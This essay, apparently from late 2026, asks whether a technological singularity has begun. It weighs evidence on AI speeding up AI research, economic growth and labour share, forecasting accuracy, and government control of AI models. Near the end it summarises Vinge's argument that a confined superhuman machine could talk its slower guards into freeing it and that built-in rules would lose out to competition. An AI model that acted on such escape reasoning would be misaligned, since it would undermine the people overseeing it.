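Epoch AI found the same earlier acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The exception was a set of programming tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such tasks, so the acceleration may have been largest on the tasks that developers were training for. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

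### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast.

A speed-up of two in overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, gives the reasoning:

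1. Capability depends on both better software and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total.
2. Software progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling software progress through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.
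3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace.

Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates an increase of four to nine times at the start and perhaps ten times by now. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff give a similar figure of about twelve times.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are bad at estimating how much a tool speeds them up. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, saying that its small sample, coarse questions and framing meant it provided little evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The figure of twelve comes from later reports, but METR's general point that calibrated answers are hard to get still applies.

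Anthropic's code provides harder evidence. By the second quarter of 2026, its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

One objection is that coding may not be what limits research. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work that AI can't speed up, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work as before, then even instant coding could only double their output. But then they couldn't have produced eight times as much *useful* code either. Either the other work is less of an obstacle than the objection assumes, or much of the new code isn't very useful.

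Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic's research has accelerated but attributes less of the acceleration to AI. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, labour alone would have to rise 3.5-fold to double software progress, but it would only have to double if chips for experiments doubled too. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration once these chips are counted.

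Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That doesn't rule out computing power as a cause, because a company can give its researchers more of it for experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. If Tadepalli is right, the loop is real but partly depends on buying chips, so it can't accelerate faster than Anthropic can obtain them.

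### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI provided a different kind of evidence in November 2026, when it published its own figures for pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use this measure for shared safety standards and published the figures as a first step (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

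*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell further in the nine months after the break than in the four years before. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

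*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast.

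The capability indexes don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. Until somebody confirms it, OpenAI's record does little to corroborate the doubling at Anthropic, which METR measured with one of those indexes.

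There is also an ordinary explanation for the break. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If two years of human research and unused computing power reached the models within a few months, the loss would drop sharply without any help from AI.

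If this explanation is right, progress was artificially slow in the earlier period as well as artificially fast in the later one. If OpenAI's loss would normally have fallen by 0.044 a year, for instance, the acceleration would be 3.5-fold instead of sevenfold. The explanation can also be tested, because a company can only catch up once. If the loss keeps falling this fast through 2027 without a matching jump in computing power, gw's explanation will be much harder to defend.

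### Chips and research judgement

METR saw no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific potential bottlenecks. Davidson thinks the evidence counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. The evidence doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also show their advantages only in very large training runs, in which case more or better research labour wouldn't be enough to find them on a small computer.

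Anthropic's spending suggests that it doesn't expect software alone to be enough. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power, and expects it to need more.

If experiments are scarce, it matters a great deal which ones AI chooses to run. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this judgement in *TASTE* by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score at least as well as the model about one time in 25. Wang (2026) reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

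These results are surprising next to the mathematical proofs of the same autumn, and they suggest that people still play an important part in deciding what to work on. But the test is small, and its labels are based on experts' opinions, not on which projects succeeded. Safety proposals are also unusually hard to judge. Researchers can test a change to pretraining quickly and automatically by checking whether it lowers the loss, so AI with poor judgement could still make progress there by trying many ideas, though it would need more chips.

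### What would show an explosion?

The evidence that AI assists in AI development is overwhelming, and there is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, though the size of AI's contribution is uncertain. No comparable evidence supports an intelligence explosion. METR compared the average pace in two periods, so its result can't distinguish a one-time speed-up from the start of a continuing acceleration. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's scores have followed a roughly straight line since the pace changed, as OpenAI's did after 2024.

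Feedback could be strong even if progress follows a straight line. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra argues, even a steady pace requires more and more research labour, and AI must be supplying most of the increase. Davidson considers the METR results a moderate reason to think an explosion is more likely, but says "It could still go either way."

To find out, a laboratory could time several successive halvings of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed loss. It would have to keep the number of staff and of chips used for experiments constant, or correct for their growth. If the halving times kept shrinking as AI did more of the research, that would be evidence of an explosion. If they stayed the same or grew even when AI did nearly all the research, that would be evidence against one. OpenAI's loss record could supply some of this data if the company also published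 the computing power used to train each model.

Such a test might take years. If r is 1.2 and the first halving takes 12 months, the second would be less than six weeks shorter, which would be easy to miss in data as noisy as METR's. The fifth would take 37% less time than the first, but it would end more than four years after the first began. If r is 2, the third halving would take half as long as the first, and the difference would be hard to overlook.

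## Does the economy show a singularity?

The US economy grew by about 2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is ordinary for a rich country and far below any threshold economists have proposed for a singularity. A fall in workers' share of income, which should be an early sign of a singularity, has become clearer, but there are other explanations for it.

### Why economists look for accelerating growth

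Economic growth has stayed steady mainly because the supply of people is limited, and AI might remove that limit. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that growth in world output accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, while income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. Both facts fit Kremer's model, a loop in which people make inventions and inventions feed more people. The loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more inventors.

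If machines could do all the work that people do, including research, an economy could once again turn extra output into extra workers, this time by building more machines. Davidson counts growth in world output of more than 30% a year as explosive. At 30% a year, the world economy would double every 2.6 years.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes world output as having gone through three periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the last. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The change from farming to industry made growth about 60 times as fast. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to three months, and one as large as the change from hunting to farming would cut it to about three weeks. *A note on historical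 economic growth* quotes Hanson's conclusion that such a shift could well come within a hundred years if a new transition resembles the old ones.

That condition is hard to check because there have been only two transitions and the early figures are rough. Hanson used a series that Brad DeLong had built by joining estimates of world output to older estimates of population, so the doubling time for farming depends heavily on guesses about how many people were alive.

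DeLong's figures can also look more like a hyperbola than a series of steps. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, successive doublings of world output since the year 0 took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

If economic growth was hyperbolic until the 1970s, a singularity would start with doubling times getting shorter again. If Hanson is right, the growth rate would instead stay roughly constant and then become dozens of times faster within a fairly short period.

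### Growth in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that rate, the economy would double in about 16 years, almost exactly the doubling time Hanson gives for the industrial era. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports growth of 1.1% within the quarter, compared with the 100% expected in an economy that doubled every three months.

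Growth in that quarter was also unusually high. A chart by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. Growth in the next two quarters was 2.1% and 2.2%. Over all four quarters, the economy grew about 2.2%, a rate that would double it in 32 years.

Even these numbers are uncertain, because they get revised. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put third-quarter growth at 3.4%. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), published in August, put second-quarter growth at 1.5%, but the later figure was 2.2%. Such revisions are about as large as the break in the trend that someone might claim to see in one or two quarters.

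Brown attributes part of the latest upward revision to investment in AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later puts it to good use, just as laying railway track raised output in the 1840s. This growth shows that companies expect a lot from AI, but it doesn't yet show that AI is making the rest of the economy more productive.

### Why fast computers aren't enough

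Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asks what would have to be true for progress in computing to speed up the whole economy. Computing costs fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but economic growth did not rise sharply. He attributes this to people needing physical goods such as food as well as information, and to almost all production requiring labour, energy and materials.

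The answer depends on how easily firms can use computing in place of everything else, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour every year. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms raise the ratio of computing to labour by about 12.5% a year, so their spending on computing relative to wages rises by about 2.5% a year despite the lower price. If the elasticity is 0.8, the ratio rises by only 8% a year, and relative spending on computing falls by about 2%.

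In the first case, computing eventually becomes nearly all of what firms use. Since factories can make more computers but not more people, growth then reinforces itself. In the second case, computing becomes almost free and almost irrelevant, because the economy can't grow much faster than the supply of whatever is still scarce.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and information technology that improves by 10% a year. Growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years". By then, output is roughly proportional to the amount of computing, and each unit of computing produces 10% more every year. The growth rate therefore also rises by about 10% a year, doubling every seven years.

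In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. So an economic singularity, unlike the intelligence explosion that Good described, could happen without AI getting better at improving AI.

The beginning of a singularity would be very hard to see in the economy. Suppose an economy grows by 2.2% a year and its growth rate rises by a tenth every year, as fast as in the late stages of the simulation. It would be growing by 2.4% after one year and 3.2% after four, which an ordinary economy can also do in a good year.

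### Nordhaus's tests, rerun

Nordhaus therefore looked for other signs as well as faster growth. He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year and applied six tests to American data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015. The last column of the table gives the closest comparison possible with 2026 figures.

| Test | Why a singularity would move it | Nordhaus's result | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
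| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital | Growth can run away only if it is above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | 0.25 between AI's output and human effort in software |
| Productivity growth | Output rises faster and faster for the same inputs | Negative | Negative: close to the average since 1947 |
| Capital's share of income | Machines do more of the work, so their owners receive more of the income | Positive, but a century away | Positive, and stronger |
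| Capital relative to output | Cheap, improving computers pile up faster than output grows | Negative | Needs figures for the capital stock, which quarterly GDP releases don't contain |
| Information technology's share of all capital | Computers and software crowd out other equipment | Positive, but more than a century away | Probably positive, given spending on data centres |
| Productivity outside information technology | Gains that official statistics miss in computing should still appear in the industries that use it | Negative | Negative in manufacturing |

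Productivity is the most direct test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that hourly output grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, up from the bureau's first estimate of 2.1% in November. The average since 1947 is 2.2%. In the third quarter alone, hourly output grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. The growth in that earlier quarter was a rebound from lockdowns and did not lead to a lasting boom.

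A better argument for a change is that hourly output has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. However, the later period starts three years before ChatGPT, and hourly output also rises when firms buy more equipment, which they have been doing on a huge scale. Nordhaus avoided this second problem by using total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together. Its growth peaked in the 1950s and was only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.

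Whether steady 2.3% growth is impressive depends on what would have happened otherwise. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence from many countries that total factor productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. If that is the normal pattern, an economy that keeps up its old percentage growth rate is doing better than expected. The recent improvement would then be more notable than a comparison with the average since 1947 suggests, but it still isn't runaway growth.

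The last test deals with the objection that statisticians can't measure what computers do. If a bank, an airline or a car factory works better because of badly measured software, its output per worker should still rise. Nordhaus found no broad rise of this kind through 2014. In 2026, hourly output in American manufacturing was 0.1% lower than a year before, but this is a weak version of his test, because manufacturing is only one part of the economy and not the part where AI is most useful.

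The tests have weaknesses. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, objects that they use a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model that makes strong assumptions about how technology will change the economy. Nordhaus also gets his dates of a century or more by extending slow trends in a straight line, which makes sense if technology improves at a steady 10% a year. If AI research led to an intelligence explosion, those trends would no longer predict what comes next, and his tests would give little warning.

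### The falling labour share

Workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector has fallen to 52.7%, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. On a broader measure, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, as the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

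Nordhaus would count this in favour of a singularity. He defines capital's share as everything that doesn't go to labour, so it is now 47.3% in the business sector. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. He found that the share had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 and calculated that it would reach 80% around 2100. At the same pace, it would now reach 80% in about 2096, close to his original estimate. If it rose by a full percentage point a year, it would reach 80% around 2059.

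The decline also began long before machines could write code or prove theorems. Nordhaus says economists do not understand its causes well, and that some analysts attribute a substantial part of it to housing or to measurement errors. "Capital income" in these statistics includes rent, oil royalties, depreciation and some of what the self-employed earn by working. Other possible causes are the move of factory work to poorer countries, weaker unions, and large firms' power to charge high prices.

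Market power might matter a lot in 2026. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that corporate earnings rose 23% in a year, while the economy grew 6% before adjusting for inflation. That implies earnings were about 11.5% of GDP a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from AI companies and their suppliers, which can charge high prices while chips are scarce. In that case, AI would be lowering labour's share through a temporary shortage rather than by replacing workers.

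Wages can help distinguish these explanations. In Nordhaus's model, workers' share of income shrinks, but the economy grows so fast that their pay still soars, by 200% a year in year 80. A falling labour share together with accelerating wages would therefore be much better evidence for his mechanism than a falling share alone. Hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation over the year to the third quarter. This doesn't refute the model, whose early decades also look unremarkable, but market power and the other explanations fit the data at least as well.

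Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, a trade publication. This counts against the idea that machines have already replaced workers on a large scale. It is weak evidence about whether Nordhaus's version of the singularity has begun, because in that version everyone can keep a job until the end.

### Do new firms mean new output?

The Stripe letter dated the singularity to January 2026 because of a surge in new firms. The official data for checking such a claim are the Census Bureau's Business Formation Statistics, which count applications for the tax number that American firms need to hire people. The bureau separately counts the applications most likely to lead to a business with a payroll.

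Business applications already rose by more than half once, from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.4 million in 2021. The usual explanations are the pandemic, the government payments that came with it and the move to online shopping. Nobody needed generative AI to start those firms, and few people took the increase as a sign of a singularity. A surge in 2026 would have to be clearly larger, or last longer, before it suggested anything more.

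A business application also doesn't necessarily add much to output. Someone may apply for a tax number to sell candles at weekends, to do the same job as before as a contractor, or to split one company into two for tax reasons. Firms founded in early 2026 may take a year or more to hire anyone, so official statistics won't show for some time how many of them became employers.

App stores provide a quicker test, because they record how many people use each new product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks new apps in four marketplaces. Since mid-2025, releases of new apps have accelerated sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and have risen more mildly in Google Play. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.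 If new firms are like new apps, the number of firms could rise greatly without much effect on the economy.

### More code, slightly more software

Demirer and colleagues mainly studied how much AI increases programmers' output. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code, to agents that carry out whole tasks on their own.

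| What they counted | After adopting all the AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready to use) | 1.3 times |

News reports usually mention the 180% increase in coding activity, shown as 2.8 in the table, but releases rose by only 30%. The effect of AI gets smaller as the measure gets closer to something a customer could use.

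Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links. People still have to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and manage the release, and these steps have sped up much less than writing code has. From the pattern in the table, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next.

An elasticity that low limits how much extra code can raise output. Suppose, as an invented example, that code and human review matter equally at first and the amount of review stays fixed. Producing 2.8 times as much code would then raise output by 24%, while producing an infinite amount would raise it by only 26%.

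This counts against Nordhaus's mechanism being at work, since it requires an elasticity above 1 and software is where AI is most advanced. But the two numbers measure different things. Nordhaus's figure covers labour and capital in the whole economy over decades, during which firms can reorganise, while Demirer's covers successive steps of one process over a few years. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which may be where some of the largest gains are.

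### Are organisations slow, or are the statistics?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organisational change limits the speed of AI's effects more than AI's abilities do, though they expect those abilities to keep improving quickly. Their example is medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. On this view, we should expect gaps like the one between code and releases across the economy, and they will close as fast as firms and regulators change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call even electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so they aren't predicting that AI will be unimportant.

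People who expect a fast transformation can answer that AI could do the slow steps too. More reliable code would need less review, and a model that was good at reviewing could take over that step. Kapoor and colleagues reply that this skips the hard part. They tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They don't treat the limits as fixed, though, and want to find out, for instance, how to make drug testing faster.

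The other reading is that the economy has changed more than the statistics show, which is surely true to some extent. For instance, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 added almost nothing to GDP because nobody bought it. Free or very cheap AI services also count for little in GDP, however much people value them. And statisticians have trouble measuring the price of software that keeps improving. IANS reports that much of the upward revision to investment in the third quarter came from new data on software prices, so measured growth rose partly because officials changed their estimate of how much software a dollar buys.

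Only an enormous measurement error could hide a singularity. Suppose that AI services make up 3% of the economy and that statisticians underestimate their growth by 50 percentage points a year. True economic growth would then be 1.5 points higher than measured growth, or about 3.7% instead of 2.2%. Even with an error that serious, growth would still be far below 20% a year.

A delay is more plausible than a huge error. Computers spread through American offices for years before economists could find much sign of them in productivity figures. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the new apps are poor or people just need time to find them. The second explanation can be tested. If it is right, apps launched in 2025 and 2026 should gain users over the next few years, and new firms from the same period should start to hire.

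The delay could also end suddenly. Nordhaus gives the example of aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none means the number of pilots no longer limits output. Likewise, if a job has ten equally long steps and AI does nine of them instantly, a worker can finish ten times as many jobs. Once AI does the tenth, the number of workers no longer limits how many jobs get done. As long as people remain essential to one step in most kinds of work, growth could look ordinary even while AI is taking over the other steps. The ordinary growth of 2026 is therefore good evidence that no economic singularity is under way, but weaker evidence about how far away one is.

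## Have people lost the ability to predict or control events?

Prediction and control need separate tests because people can have one without the other. A croupier can stop a roulette wheel without knowing where the ball will land, and meteorologists can often predict days ahead where a hurricane will come ashore but can't turn it back. In 2025 and 2026, forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics but were often close on other things. Governments and voters could still limit AI when they tried, though none of them tried to stop it.

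### Why greater minds might be unpredictable

Vinge bases his argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* on a comparison between people and other animals. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which works by trial and error in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to do this much faster than us would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals, and that we therefore couldn't foresee what they would build.

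Vernor Vinge thought science fiction writers were the first to notice that the future was becoming hard to predict. They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" quite close to the present.

Vinge also distinguished minds that think faster than ours from minds that think better. A human-like mind running a million times faster than ours would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds, but people could in principle reach the same ideas given enough time. A dog's mind running at that speed might never have a human insight. Vinge's claim that people can't predict what happens after the singularity is most convincing if the machines think better than we do, not just faster.

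The argument is about what happens once superhuman minds exist. No machine yet surpasses people across intellectual work in general, so the forecasting failures of 2026 are different. People failed to predict *when* machines would gain an ability. Vinge expected that sort of surprise too, and thought the event that set off the singularity might astonish even the researchers responsible, but many surprises have nothing to do with a singularity.

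If people had reached Vinge's wall, you would expect forecasts to fail on many subjects and in no consistent direction. Forecasters couldn't correct for such errors the way they can when they always underestimate the speed of change.

### How far off were the forecasts?

In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records on geopolitical questions) took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions with known outcomes. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the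 actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

The same people were much too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 32 and 60 times the actual amount, so very large errors aren't unique to AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended existing trends, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

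One-year forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions of 421 people with the year-end results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
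| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

These forecasters were hardly typical. Most came through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. But their forecasts of particular numbers were mostly close, which a general expectation of fast progress would not guarantee.

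In mathematics, AI advanced much faster than forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. An AI proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, appeared in 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just days before the proof appeared. Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier.

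*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. The experts also gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives their estimates for earlier dates as 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030.

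Those early figures look worse than they are. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, at least two years after publication. A solution therefore had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027. Experts who said 10% will be scored as too optimistic, even though the proof came in 2026. But the rule doesn't account for the AI researchers' forecast of 2054 or Tao's of 2050.

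A median date also doesn't show how unsure forecasters were. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for AI to solve one alone and for a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. But they put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 26.5%, so they should be only mildly surprised if it does.

Todd finds that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public most of all. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they promised within six months took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable quantities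 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Yet the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

So on most measures, events fell between the ordinary forecasts and the boldest ones. That is some evidence that people can still predict events, but it is weaker than it seems. With enough forecasters, someone will usually turn out to have been right, and it is hard to know beforehand whom to believe.

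Better evidence is that people could find and fix the causes of some of the errors. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. He thinks many of his early forecasts were too low because he didn't trust the faster trend that began in 2024, so he forecast values between that trend and the old one. He also hadn't appreciated that when progress is exponential, a benchmark score that doubles from 2% to 4% should later double from 10% to 20%, not rise to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

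Most forecasters, Todd included, also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Anyone who says that people can no longer predict events has to explain why these forecasts were accurate.

### When is surprise enough?

One response to the Riemann proof is that a problem solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected. Häggström calls most arguments of this kind "cope". He quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who agrees but replies that much more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than expected. Soares's reply is a good reason to be less sure about how fast AI research will go, but it concerns a possible future discovery, so it can't show that events have already become unpredictable.

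History has had bigger surprises, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, which very few people expected that January. The fall changed Europe, but people went on predicting harvests, train times and most election results about as well as before. For a singularity, surprises would have to spread from subject to subject, or the period over which people can forecast would have to keep shrinking.

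To test that second possibility, somebody would have to ask forecasters the same kinds of questions every year and compare their errors. Suppose forecasters could roughly predict what AI would do three years ahead in 2022, but only one year ahead in 2025 and one month ahead in 2027. If that trend continued, they would soon be unable to forecast AI at all. The record so far is mixed. Forecasters did well on several benchmarks a year ahead, but days before the Riemann proof, their forecast of its date was still off by nine years.

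### Mathematicians who changed their plans

Some people were surprised by changes in their own career prospects. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) asked 268 graduate students and postdocs whether their chance of staying in academic mathematics had changed over the previous couple of months. About 70% said it had fallen. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that only 9% said it had risen and that 77% felt less motivated to do research. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October, and well before the Riemann proof.

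The sample isn't random. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that the three MIT students meant to survey only their own department, but the questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions. Worried people may have been more likely to pass it on and fill it in. The question also measures only the direction of the change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 80% to 75% counts the same as someone who has almost decided to leave.

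Other mathematicians were more cheerful. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) calls the reactions on mathematics blogs "generally positive and encouraging", though everyone there expects daily work to change. People who write on those blogs aren't a random sample either, and many may already have permanent jobs.

A doctorate usually takes several years, so a student who began in 2023 had planned for a profession that looked very different by the time of the survey. In that sense, the respondents had lost some ability to plan, but they still made predictions. Romero reports that 76% expected getting a tenured job to become harder for them, and only 7% expected it to become easier. They were changing their plans because they thought they could see what was coming, which is nearly the opposite of being unable to predict the future.

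The survey is a rather better fit with the definition Ulam attributed to von Neumann, at least in this one profession. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that mathematicians couldn't go back to working in the old way even if AI stopped improving today. They want universities to stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. However, handloom weavers went through something worse in the early nineteenth century, and a change that makes one occupation unrecognisable falls far short of doing the same to human affairs as a whole.

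DeepTech reports that more than half of the respondents who use AI in their research dislike doing so, yet more than 60% pay for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on AI. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish, which discourages any one student from stopping while others keep paying.

### Can anyone still stop it?

Vinge expected the same kind of competition to defeat any government ban, and he didn't think locking up a superhuman machine would work either. If guards who thought a million times more slowly than you shut you in a house, he wrote, you would eventually find some "helpful advice" to give them that would also set you free. He expected rules built into the machine's mind to fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour the unrestricted version.

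The argument about locking machines up applies only to machines far more capable than today's. The argument about governments can be compared with what happened in 2026.

The US government has been able to control whether a leading company's best AI models stay on the market. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as licensing in practice, although an executive order the same month had called for a voluntary framework.

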